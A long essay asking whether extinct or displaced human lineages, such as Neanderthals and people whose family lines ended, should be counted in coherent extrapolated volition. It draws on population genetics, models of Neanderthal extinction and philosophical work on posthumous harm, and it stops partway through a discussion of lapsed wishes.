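# Should lineages that lost evolutionary competition count in coherent extrapolated volition?

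## What coherent extrapolated volition is and whose wishes it counts

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do, assuming somebody has already learned how to make it pursue a chosen goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published it in 2004. Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI's builders need a list of whose wishes to include, and the standard list holds every human alive at the time. It leaves out the dead, including Neanderthals, peoples wiped out by conquerors, and individuals whose family lines ended. Whether any of them belong on the list depends first on what the list does.

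A more direct plan would be to write down some good values and have the AI pursue those. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) objected that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI with a list of ten principles would disregard nearly everything people care about. He also objected that the people who wrote the list might be wrong. He expected later generations to condemn some ordinary practice of 2004 as his own condemned slavery, and his candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He wanted a starting point that could outgrow its programmers' mistakes.

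### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for A. Fred's *decision* is box A, but Yudkowsky says that in a sense Fred wants box B, and he calls this Fred's *volition*. A friend who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

Extrapolated volition is what one being would want if it knew more, reasoned better and understood itself better. The AI would start from a model of Fred's mind, add facts that Fred lacks, and work out what the improved Fred would choose. Yudkowsky calls this process "the dynamic", and in 2004 he described its contents as "something complicated".

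In the box example, the improvement is tiny. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks what Fred would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, which might change him into someone his present self would not recognise. Yet he already has wishes that bear on the question. He would not want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what either is. The method can handle most of the dead only if it can handle this Fred, because they resemble him far more than they resemble a programmer.

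The 2004 definition has eight clauses. The diamond example illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" covers thinking better as well as quicker. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would prefer a simpler rig after another week's thought. "Were more the people we wished we were" concerns motives. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve, and the explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he had less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. "Had grown up farther together" means that the model has to include how people change one another's minds, rather than extrapolate each person in isolation.

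The remaining clauses govern what the AI does with the results. It should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". Where humanity's course is still unpredictable, it should leave the options open and wait. It should act where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Under the last two clauses, the AI should use only those desires and traits that a person would want it to use, and it should rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that.

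### How much agreement it takes

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and he expected to replace them with something better. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can predict is a 30% chance that a man will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the man as he is now. At short distance, he would agree after hearing the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

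*Coherence* is strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are neither spread nor muddled on the issue, without strong disagreement from others. It increases with how many people actively agree, how strongly they feel, and how settled their views are. In Yudkowsky's example, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He gave no formula for weighing these factors, but if one simply multiplied numbers by strength, each member of the smaller group would have to care more than six times as much as each member of the larger group for the smaller group to prevail.

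He also had a reason to expect more coherence than the news would suggest. Feuding peoples want contrary things, so their hatreds cancel out, while goodwill towards everyone, of the kind he attributed to Gandhi and Martin Luther King, adds up. This would presumably hold for a feud between a vanished people and those who displaced them, if both were counted. But he did not want the AI to manufacture agreement. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, he thought the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

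Steering humanity into one narrow future requires a great deal of consensus, much more than ruling one out. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% probability that people's unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody can now follow. This would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecake there is. Distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't", because a mistaken "do this" can close off every other option, while a mistaken "don't" closes off only one.

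This means that a small group gains more from a place on the list if its members firmly share an objection than if they firmly share an ambition. That gain may not be secure, because Yudkowsky soon had second thoughts about these rules.

### A procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky calls CEV an *initial dynamic*, meaning a starting procedure for working out what procedure people would want. Once the AI had a fair approximation of humanity's volition, the result could be a constitution, a legislative process, a different AI, or an instruction for the system to shut itself down. The programmers would only need to get enough right at the outset for the procedure to correct the rest.

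In a passage he left in the final text as a record of changing his mind, Yudkowsky admitted that he had conflated CEV as a way of asking what people want with CEV as an arrangement to live under, which he called a "Nice Place to Live". He decided that the rules about consensus belonged mostly to the second, because a starting procedure that demanded compromise on everything might never get enough agreement to replace itself. He now thought that a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite the procedure outright, at which point a minority that had been counting on its veto would lose it.

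Those on the list can amend it, but Yudkowsky allowed that its first version might still matter. He thought different acceptable starting points might lead to different outcomes, each stable and each the best by its own standard, or might all lead to much the same one.

The list shows how the first of these could happen. If the AI starts with living people only, and on reflection they see no reason to admit the dead, the list stays as it is. If it starts with the living and the dead together, and on reflection they see no reason to expel anyone, that list also stays as it is. The people on each list would approve of it, and nothing in either list would show that the other was the better start. But if the living, starting alone, would vote to add the dead, both starts lead to the same list and the choice between them matters much less. Much of the disagreement over the list comes from different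 expectations about whether the two starts would lead to the same result.

Yudkowsky considered a harsher version, in which 80% of humanity forms one coherent bloc, 20% forms another, and the 80% votes to disenfranchise the rest. He called this "a real possibility" but declined to write a rule against it, because programmers who adjust the procedure until it gives the result they want have taken the decision away from humanity. The 20% would at least have a vote before losing it, unlike anyone who was never included.

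### Where CEV stands now

People still argue about CEV in 2025 and 2026, but its author, Yudkowsky, does not recommend it for a first attempt. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the fullest later statement of the idea, describes it as the ideal use of a superintelligence for people who can already align one on very complicated targets, and recommends that they build something far more limited first. In a signed note there in 2023, Yudkowsky added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for humans of present intelligence to attempt. The discussion forum LessWrong's topic page, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026, lists two main problems, which are that CEV would be very difficult to implement and that human values may not converge. That same month, the LessWrong writer habryka (2026) defended the claim in the title of his post, *Vladimir Putin’s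 CEV is probably not that bad*. If he is right, the choice of whom to extrapolate matters less than it seems, because the outcome depends mostly on the extrapolation itself. Yudkowsky did write "This essay is already obsolete!" about his original essay, but he was referring to its confusion of a starting procedure with a place to live, and he kept CEV as the starting procedure. An older copy of the LessWrong topic page and a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article wrongly report that he thought CEV itself obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. He also wrote that he might scrap the idea entirely in 2005, but the later Arbital article defends it at length, which is good evidence that he did not.

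### Who is on the list

The Arbital article uses the term *extrapolation base* for the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. Beings in the base have *direct inclusion*, meaning that their own volitions help to set the result. Those outside it can have only *indirect inclusion*, where they get whatever regard the beings in the base would want to give them.

Arbital's example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964. Direct inclusion would mean that the AI models Szilard's mind as well as the surviving evidence permits, extrapolates what he would want, and combines the result with everyone else's. Indirect inclusion would mean that Szilard counts for exactly as much as living people would, on reflection, want him to count. That might be nothing, or it might be a great deal, since they could vote to bring him into the base on the next round. They might also honour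 some of his hopes without letting his judgement affect the outcome.

The 2004 paper describes CEV as the extrapolated volition of "humankind", which could include the dead, but the rest of the text narrows it to the living. Yudkowsky writes of six billion people, of "those billions now in existence", and of basing the initial dynamic on humanity's billions "as they exist today". One of his correspondents, Christian Rovner, asked whether the data would be the volitions of "current and historical humans". In reply, Yudkowsky explained how to model individual minds but did not address whether historical humans would be included.

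Arbital's definition removes the ambiguity by specifying that the AI does what "currently existing humans" would want. This is the *living base*, which includes only the humans alive at a given time. The article counts very young children and uncontacted tribes who know nothing of AI. It also counts any retrievable cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen after legal death in the hope of reviving them, so the standard list is slightly broader than the name "living base" implies.

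The question is whether the extrapolation base of the initial dynamic should include members of *losing lineages*, meaning lines of descent or peoples that died out or lost their place while a rival persisted, or whether those members should be included only indirectly. This is a narrower question than whether they matter, since someone could think the Neanderthals matter enormously and still leave them out of the base, trusting the living to do right by them. It also goes beyond what people owe their own ancestors, because many who lost have no living descendants.

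The literature on CEV contains little about the dead. The Arbital article leaves them out in two short paragraphs, chiefly on the ground that "the people who are still alive" is a simple line on which everyone can agree. An unnamed commenter below the article lists equal weight for all humans who have ever lived among several rival schemes, but does not argue for it. The LessWrong topic page lists dozens of posts, including a case for counting sentient non-humans and a case for a more selective base, but none of the titles refers to the dead. The closest to a longer treatment is *What we owe the past*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. By one reader's summary, it argues that ethical decisions should rest partly on the views that past people held or would have held, though it does not discuss CEV in those terms. The two Arbital paragraphs treat deceased humans as a single class, although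 a Neanderthal, a Roman who died childless and a farmer whose grandchildren grew up speaking the conqueror's language did not all lose the same thing.

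## Which lineages lost, and in what sense

The Neanderthal, the childless Roman and the farmer with the conquered grandchildren lost in different senses. A person loses in the genealogical sense if nobody alive descends from them, in the genetic sense if nobody alive has inherited any of their DNA, and in the cultural sense if their language and way of life have disappeared. People often lose in one sense but not another. The farmer lost culturally but may have millions of living descendants. The Roman has no descendants, but hundreds of millions of people speak languages that grew out of his.

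Neanderthals and Denisovans died out as populations, but some of their DNA survives in living people. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from around 400,000 to around 40,000 years ago. Denisovans were a sister group in Asia, known mostly from DNA. Both had children with *Homo sapiens*. Most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa get roughly 1 to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some peoples of New Guinea and the Philippines get a few per cent from Denisovans. Different people carry different fragments, so humanity as a whole retains much more Neanderthal DNA than any one person does. Geneticists have sequenced six early *Homo sapiens* who lived in Eurasia while Neanderthals were still there, and four of them had recent Neanderthal ancestors, so the interbreeding was not a freak event.

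Other extinct relatives made no known genetic contribution to living people. Researchers have bones but no DNA from *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, and *Homo naledi*, from South Africa. They therefore have nothing to compare with living genomes and cannot rule out a contribution from either species.

Some *Homo sapiens* lineages also died out. A woman whose skull was found at Zlatý kůň, in Czechia, lived about 45,000 years ago, and her people seem to have contributed nothing to later populations. Other *Homo sapiens* groups had reached the Levant more than 100,000 years ago, and researchers now think that these earlier lineages died out too (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025, *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*). Genetic evidence suggests that *Homo sapiens* DNA was already entering Neanderthal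 populations 200,000 to 250,000 years ago, so DNA from some failed *Homo sapiens* lineages survived for a while in Neanderthals, another lineage that lost.

Displaced ancestors have living descendants, but their people or way of life lost out to another. The farmer is an example, as are many of the hunter-gatherers whose land went to farmers. A person also has ancestors from whom they inherited no DNA, and these make up most of their distant ancestors.

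### Ancestors of everyone or of no one

Anyone who lived long enough ago is an ancestor of either everyone alive today or no one. The statistician Joseph Chang showed why in 1999, using a simple model in which the population stays the same size and each child gets two parents picked at random from the previous generation.

Chang proved that in a large population the most recent common ancestor of everybody lived about log₂ *n* generations ago, where *n* is the population size. For one million people, that is about 20 generations, and doubling the population adds only one more. Someone whose descendants doubled each generation would have 1,048,576 of them in the 20th generation if no branches overlapped. Branches do overlap, which slows the spread of descendants, but among a million people a few get a head start from unusually large families.

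Most people in that generation are ancestors of only some of the living. This middle group shrinks in earlier generations and is empty after about 1.77 log₂ *n* generations, which is about 35 generations for a population of one million. Everyone who lived before then is an ancestor either of the whole present population or of nobody in it. At 30 years per generation, the two dates are about 600 and 1,050 years ago.

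In the model, about 20% of people eventually have no living descendants. People have two children on average, but the number varies by chance, and the probability of having none is e⁻², or 13.5%. Others have children, but all of their children's lines end. If *q* is the probability that a person's line eventually ends, then *q* = e^(−2(1 − *q*)), which gives *q* ≈ 0.203. So about two thirds of the people without living descendants never had children, and most of the rest had children but no grandchildren. A line that survives the first few generations is very unlikely to end later.

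These dates are much more recent than the ones people may remember from genetics. In *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks recalls the excitement over evidence that everyone's all-female line leads back to one woman who lived 100,000 to 200,000 years ago. Chang pointed out that the all-female line is only one path through a family tree, and that the other paths lead to much more recent shared ancestors. According to the published *Discussion* (1999) of his paper, the time back to a common ancestor grows with the logarithm of the population if each child has two parents, but in proportion to the population itself if each has only one.

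People don't choose mates at random from a million others, so Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, built two further models in which people tend to marry within their own social group and some groups live in relative isolation. In these models the common ancestor lived earlier, but not much earlier. Olson's summary, *Research on Ancestry*, puts this person probably in the first millennium BC and explains the result with the mathematics of small-world networks, in which a few chance links between clusters make the whole network behave almost like one cluster. A single migrant who has children in a new place adds all of their own ancestors to the ancestry of the people there. A few thousand years before the common ancestor, each person then alive was an ancestor of either everyone living today or no one living today.

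The exact dates depend on how often people moved between remote places. A group with no outside contact for 10,000 years would push both dates back at least that far. But Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, which leaves a lot of room for error. If these models are roughly right, any Neanderthal with a living descendant is an ancestor of everyone alive today, including people in Africa who carry very little Neanderthal DNA.

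The same reasoning applies within the Neanderthal population. Suppose 5,000 Neanderthals mixed freely. By Chang's formula, roughly four fifths of those alive about 22 generations before contact with *Homo sapiens* would be ancestors of every Neanderthal alive at contact, including the ones whose children joined our species. Real Neanderthals lived in small, isolated groups, so the true share could be far lower and the number of generations much larger. Still, many who lived long before contact may be our ancestors, while most of the last Neanderthals, who saw their groups disappear, probably are not.

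So nobody can be both an ancestor of living people and a loser in the genealogical sense. Including "our ancestors" in the extrapolation base would admit both the conquerors and the conquered, and leave out the people whose lines ended. Anyone who wants to include ancestors *who lost* must mean those who lost genetically or culturally.

A lineage can easily lose genetically and still have living descendants. Parents pass on DNA in long pieces, and each generation of shuffling adds only a few dozen cuts. Twenty generations back, a person has about a million places in their family tree but only a little over a thousand pieces of DNA, so nearly all of those places contributed none. This also limits what ancient DNA can show about the woman from Zlatý kůň. Her people left no trace that geneticists can detect, but if one of their children joined another group and founded a lasting line, everyone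 alive today would descend from that child without any sign of it in their DNA.

### Did anyone beat the Neanderthals?

A rival that outlasted a losing lineage did not necessarily cause the loss. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) tested whether Neanderthals could have died out without a competitor. They used VORTEX, a program conservation biologists use to estimate an endangered species' chances of survival. The model left out *Homo sapiens* and gave Neanderthals birth and death rates based on modern hunter-gatherers, so it did not assume they were inferior. The starting populations ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the team ran ten simulations of 10,000 years for each setting.

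Inbreeding, chance and Allee effects have been tested as possible causes of Neanderthal extinction. Allee effects are the difficulties of living at low density, such as finding a mate or enough people for a hunt. Inbreeding alone was a weak explanation. If Neanderthals carried as many harmful recessive genes as living humans do, inbreeding threatened only populations of 50. Adding inbreeding to Allee effects made no difference once a population reached 500.

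Allee effects alone did much more damage. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a given year is 33% × *N*/(*N* + *A*), where *N* is the population and *A* is the strength of the effect. A population of 1,000 died out in all ten runs once *A* reached 301, which cuts the share from 33% to about 25%, or from a birth every three years to one every four. Four years is within the range of averages for hunter-gatherer peoples, which runs from 2.3 to 5.4 years. Even with a birth every 3.6 years, at least one run in ten ended in extinction.

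This result is less surprising than it looks because, without Allee effects, the simulated population grew by only about 0.8% a year. A modest drop in births was enough to turn that growth into decline. Vaesen and colleagues had no estimate of *A* for Neanderthals, as almost no animal has one, so they could show how strong the effect would have to be but not how strong it was. Since the birth and death rates came from modern humans, a *Homo sapiens* population of the same size would have been in the same danger.

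Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues found similar fragility in their own model in *Living on the edge* (2019). In the model, Neanderthals went extinct in less than 2,000 years if survival among the youngest children fell by a little under 1.5%, and in 10,000 years if it fell by 0.4%. They doubted that violence could be the main cause, because Neanderthals lived so far apart that fighting would have destroyed only local groups. They also doubted that deadly new diseases were the main cause, because these would have wiped out the Neanderthals faster than the archaeology suggests.

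Neanderthal numbers were small for a very long time before the extinction, which is a difficulty for any explanation based on small numbers. Genetic studies put their effective population, roughly the number who contributed children to the next generation, at no more than 3,000 to 3,900 from about 400,000 years ago until shortly before they died out. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can survive for a very long time before a long enough run of bad luck wipes it out. They add that *Homo sapiens* may have hastened the extinction simply by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another.

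But it would be quite a coincidence if the bad luck came only after several hundred thousand years, and within a few thousand years of the newcomers' arrival. Mountain gorillas have also lived in small, inbred populations for thousands of generations, but conservationists worry mainly about a recent sharp decline that probably comes from poaching and the loss of habitat to people.

There is also a problem with treating demography as a rival to competition. Extinction is a fall in population to zero, so an explanation that stops at falling numbers only redescribes the event, without explaining why births became rarer or groups more isolated. If newcomers hunted the same animals and Neanderthal women had less to eat, fewer births would be both a demographic cause and a competitive one. Similarly, crowded towns and urbanisation both helped the plague spread during the Black Death, but they were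 not independent causes. Amadei and colleagues, who favour a neutral model, accept that nobody can fully separate demographic effects from environmental and competitive ones. Pure bad luck would be an exception, but the simulations show only that it could have been enough to cause the extinction.

The best evidence on what specialists think is a survey by Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*. It asked 216 respondents, most of them academic researchers, to rate possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance from 0 to 6. Demographic causes averaged 3.41, environmental ones 3.08 and competition 2.40. Demography leads only because of one item, population size, which scored 4.44. The other demographic causes averaged 2.96, slightly below the environmental ones. Within competition, the social advantages of *Homo sapiens* scored 3.19, about the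 same as climate, while cognitive advantages scored only 2.19. The survey found no link between these ratings and the respondents' attitudes to hierarchy or to other species, which is some reassurance that they were not just expressing their politics.

The questionnaire did not list absorption as a cause, and only two people wrote it in. Yet it would change the Neanderthals' place in the classification more than any other cause. Amadei and colleagues model small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities from a much larger population outside. In their model, neither side has any advantage, but the newcomers' DNA replaces almost all of the Neanderthals' over 10,000 to 30,000 years. For example, at an invented replacement rate of 0.5% of the gene pool per 25-year generation, about 13% of the original would remain after 10,000 years and about 0.2% after 30,000.

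The absorption model needs a long period of contact, but Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* overlapped in Europe for something like 6,000 years, so it works better if one counts earlier contact in the Levant. The model also assumes an endless supply of *Homo sapiens*, and why there were so many more of them is part of what needs explaining. I would say only that absorption happened to some extent, since living people carry Neanderthal DNA, and that nobody knows how much of the disappearance it explains.

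### Clans and the Y chromosome

A similar argument applies to male lines within *Homo sapiens*. The Y chromosome passes from father to son, so it records all-male descent, as mitochondrial DNA records all-female descent. The DNA of living people indicates that Y-chromosome diversity fell sharply after farming began, to a level that would suggest one man had children for every 17 women who did. Mitochondrial DNA shows no such drop. *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups explain the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck* (Zeng, Aw and Feldman, 2018) dates the drop to 5,000 to 7,000 years ago.

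They argue that the cause was war between clans. If men live with their male relatives and fight alongside them, the men of a clan share nearly the same Y chromosome, and destroying the clan destroys that chromosome. Women marry into other clans, and the victors often take in the women of a defeated one, so mitochondrial DNA survives. The number of men need not fall much. In their simulation of 60 generations, or about 1,500 years, births restored the population after every round of killing, but when clan membership matched the Y chromosome, many Y-chromosome lines still died out early and one or a few took over.

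Zeng and colleagues make a good case against some of the alternatives. If the cause had been a few founding farmers with many descendants, diversity would have been lowest just before farming spread, but the low point came one or two thousand years later. If the cause had been inequality between men within a group, the drop should have got worse as chiefs and kings appeared, but diversity recovered at about that time. Clan war fits the recovery better, because states tend to suppress it.

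However, their simulation kills 15% of men in every generation, and the archaeological evidence on violence in this period is contradictory. *Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck* (Guyon, Guez and colleagues, 2024) simulates a large drop in Y-chromosome diversity without violent deaths. The simulated population was 1,500 people in five villages of three clans each. Some clans grew faster than others. When a clan exceeded a limit, set between 100 and 200 people, it split along family lines, so that close male relatives stayed together. After 100 generations, unequal growth and this kind of splitting had removed much of the diversity. Some real lineages have also grown much faster than others. In north-west Ireland, about one man in five probably descends from the Uí Néill, a powerful medieval dynasty.

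The peaceful explanation still allows for competition. Guyon and colleagues note that clans with higher status or better access to resources may have more children, though chance alone also makes some clans grow and others die out. Both models produce the drop, so the drop cannot show which is right. Ancient DNA has not settled the matter either. *Was descent in Neolithic and Bronze Age Europe patrilineal or bilateral?* (2025) concludes that researchers need new methods to confirm that these clan systems existed at the time. The most reliable sign of them so far is a rapid fall in Y-chromosome diversity, and evidence of fast replacement is accumulating, for example from the Corded Ware culture of Bohemia. Fast replacement would support the existence of clans, but it would not favor either explanation, because both assume clans.

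A man can lose his Y-chromosome line and still have descendants, which matters for the extrapolation base. If a man's sons all died in a feud 5,000 years ago, but his daughter married into another village and founded a lasting line, he failed to found a clan but may well be an ancestor of everyone alive.

### The candidates compared

| Candidates | How they lost | What survives | How sure this is |
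|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Disappeared as a population about 40,000 years ago | Bones, tools, and DNA in most living people; some individuals are our ancestors | Extinction and interbreeding are certain; the balance of causes is not |
| Denisovans | Disappeared as a population | A few remains, and DNA in some living peoples | Interbreeding is certain; the cause of extinction is unknown |
| *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* | Died out | Bones, but no known DNA in living people | Extinction is certain; a complete lack of descendants is not |
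| Early *Homo sapiens* groups such as the Zlatý kůň woman's | Disappeared as populations | Remains and some ancient DNA | The lack of a detectable genetic contribution is fairly secure; the lack of any descendants is unproven |
| Individuals whose family lines ended | Have no living descendants | Sometimes their language, work or ideas | Certain for people known to have died childless; for others there is only a rough estimate, about 20% in Chang's model |
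| Displaced ancestors | Lost their language, territory or way of life | Living descendants, and often DNA | Certain for many peoples; seldom traceable for individuals |
| Ancestors who passed on no DNA | Lost genetically | Living descendants | Certain that there are very many; almost impossible to identify |
| Men whose Y-chromosome lines ended | Lost the father-to-son line | Often descendants through daughters | Certain that many lines ended; the role of violence is disputed |

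## Whether extinct beings can have claims on the future

Every candidate in the table is dead, and some left only a few bones. If a being never had wishes, an AI has nothing to extrapolate. Even if it had wishes, someone could doubt that anything happening now can be good or bad for it. And if later events can be good or bad for the dead, that may only be a reason to treat them decently, as most people think they should treat animals decently without giving them votes.

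### Where wishes begin

The childless Roman wanted things just as living people do, and so did the woman from Zlatý kůň. Other human species are harder to judge. *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* had brains less than half the size of a living person's, and nobody knows what they could think about. There was probably no single moment in our own ancestry when wishes of the right kind began, though one would help us judge these cases.

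At 25 years a generation, a living woman's maternal line goes back about 24,000 generations to the time when our ancestors split from the Neanderthals' ancestors, roughly 600,000 years ago. About 250,000 generations back, it reaches an ape whose other descendants include chimpanzees, and much further back it reaches fish. Every daughter in the line resembled her mother about as closely as daughters do now, so it is hard to believe that a mother with no volition ever had a daughter who had one.

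If the living woman has a volition, and no daughter has one unless her mother did too, then her fish ancestor had one. But a fish has no view about what sort of fish it would like to be, so the argument must go wrong somewhere. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If he is right, some daughter in the line was the first to have a volition, but whoever decides which ancestors to include still has to guess which one.

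The other response is to accept that volition comes in degrees. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a common view of persons on which to be a person is just to have properties such as rationality, and a being can have more or less of these. Even if no member of a lineage was the first person, the lineage can still have early members that clearly were not persons and later members that clearly were.

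For CEV, the relevant abilities include wanting things, changing one's mind when one learns something, and wishing one were different, as Fred does when he hopes one day to hate nobody. Chimpanzees want things and learn, but we don't know whether a chimpanzee ever wishes it were less jealous. It also matters how much of the result would come from the being itself. Fred is still recognisably Fred after a friend tells him where the diamond is. A chimpanzee would need language and a great deal else before it could hold a view on artificial intelligence, and that view would then come mostly from what the AI had added.

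A sharp cut-off fits badly with gradual change in capacity. Suppose, with invented figures, that capacity runs from 0 to 1, and that the ape 250,000 generations back scores 0.3 and the living woman scores 1. Capacity then rises by an average of about three millionths per generation. If the cut-off is 0.5, a difference of that size gives a daughter a full share in humanity's future and her mother none. If weight simply equals capacity, their shares also differ by only three millionths.

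But if weight kept rising with capacity, some living adults would get more say than others, and CEV appeals partly because it doesn't do that. A compromise is to let weight rise with capacity only up to some level *k* and then stay flat, so that a being with capacity *c* gets weight min(1, *c*/*k*). If *k* is a level that ordinary adults easily reach, they all count equally, and weight still rises without a jump. John Rawls defended human equality in a similar way, by comparing people to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however close they are to the edge.

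Infants and some severely disabled people would fall below *k*, but hardly anyone would give them a smaller share. Arbital counts very young children, who can do less of what CEV needs than an adult Neanderthal could. The capacities a child will later develop don't justify treating the two differently, because the adult Neanderthal already had them. Including humans because they are human abandons capacity as the test and makes the answer depend on whether Neanderthals were human, which biologists have never agreed on.

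Large populations are a problem for graded weight too. There are perhaps 20 quadrillion ants alive, and at a billionth of a vote each they would have 20 million votes. So a graded scheme probably needs a floor as well, but a floor set where weights are already tiny creates a much smaller jump than a cut-off between nothing and a full share. Beings below the floor may still be able to suffer. Rodriguez Moret, who asks whether CEV takes enough account of sentient non-humans, notes the possible answer that humans who knew more would look after them anyway, which would be indirect inclusion.

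Neanderthals are good candidates on any of these schemes. They made tools, controlled fire and seem to have buried some of their dead, and the specialists in the 2021 survey did not rate cognitive advantages highly as a reason why *Homo sapiens* outlasted them. Only a very high *k* would leave them with much less than a full share. For the two small-brained species, a graded scheme at least lets someone who is unsure give them a partial share.

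### Whether anything can still be good or bad for them

Suppose a Neanderthal woman lived 42,000 years ago in a group of twenty and wanted the group to continue after her death. Its last member died two generations after she did. By an argument from Epicurus, this cannot have been a misfortune for her, though it seems natural to call it one, since she no longer existed when it happened. Epicurus said that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we do not exist. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, applies the same reasoning to everything that happens after a death and calls it the Problem of the Missing Subject.

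Some people accept this because they think that nothing can hurt a person who never feels its effects. Thomas Nagel's counterexample is a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while being polite to his face. He never finds out or suffers from it, yet most people would not want his life. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, extended the point to events after death by comparing two men. One man's life's work collapses just before he dies, but those around him hide it from him. The other man's work collapses shortly after he dies. Both die content. If the first man suffered a misfortune, it is hard to see why a slight difference in timing would mean that the second did not.

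Ernest Partridge agreed that the two cases go together but concluded that neither man is harmed. This is consistent, but it implies that Nagel's betrayed man has nothing to complain about as long as he never finds out. Partridge still thought it wrong to slander the dead or ignore their wills, because the living will one day need others to respect their own wills and reputations. This explains why we should honor a recent will, but it gives us little reason to count the Neanderthal, who never took part in any such practice with us. A rule of counting everyone who ever lived might still reassure people who expect to die before anybody builds the AI.

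Someone who accepts that harm need not be felt may still insist that the victim exist when he is worse off, though not necessarily when the harmful act occurs. Heathwood illustrates the distinction with a company that dumps toxic waste near the house where Jules will be born two years later. The dumping may well harm Jules, although he doesn't exist yet, because he will exist when he falls ill. The Neanderthal will not exist at any later time, and so does not meet this requirement.

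In the 1970s, Feinberg first answered that a dead person's interests outlive her, much as debts do, and that the interests themselves are harmed. *The interests of the dead* (2006) quotes Partridge's complaint that this leaves people saying "We owe X to P, and there is no P". By 1984, Feinberg had withdrawn the claim that interests themselves are harmed, because it made each interest sound like "a little person in its own right".

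He instead adopted an answer that George Pitcher published the same year in "The Misfortunes of the Dead". According to Hauskeller (2017), Pitcher held that the one harmed is the "ante-mortem person", the person who was once alive. Pitcher did not think anyone could wrong a corpse, and Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her* quotes him describing the dead as "so much dust". On this view, the Neanderthal was worse off 42,000 years ago, while she was feeding and defending her group, because what she was working for was not going to happen.

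A later event can make an earlier claim true or false without changing the past. In Heathwood's example, Mia announces that the cigarette she is smoking is her last. If she smokes another in five years, then today's cigarette was never her last. The later cigarette makes a claim about today false, but it doesn't cause anything to happen today. In the same way, the death of the last group member made it true that the woman had a wish that would fail.

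Joan Callahan objected that this assigns blame too early. If a negligent mortician buries a man who had asked for cremation, and the harm falls during the man's lifetime, then the mortician seems to be blameworthy before he has done anything. Raymond Belliotti replied that the harm can come before the blame, which starts when the mortician acts. His reply seems right, and the answer to Epicurus also answers Callahan's doubt about a missing victim. A harder problem for Pitcher is that people stop caring about many of their wishes.

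### Which wishes lapse

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguished wishes that are conditional on their own persistence from wishes that are not. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like swimming by then. If they don't, they lose nothing by staying on the beach. But as a young man, Parfit wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to be one. Likewise, the Neanderthal wanted her group to last even after she was no longer there to want it. Hardly any wishes about what happens after one's death are conditional on their own persistence, because that condition would defeat their point.

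This alone does not show that her wish still matters. Parfit lost interest in being a poet, and few people would say he owed it to his younger self to take up poetry. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who has decided to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Even if the boy had insisted that he wanted the ride whether or not he still liked the idea at fifty, it would be odd to put the reluctant fifty-year-old on a roller coaster for the boy's sake.

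The obvious difference is that the man of fifty has changed his mind and the dead woman has not. Heathwood doubts that this is enough, because people could ignore the boy's wish just as well if he had lost it through a blow to the head. But even then the man still has his own wishes about how to spend his birthday, and it is natural to listen to him instead, whereas the dead woman has no later self who wants something else.

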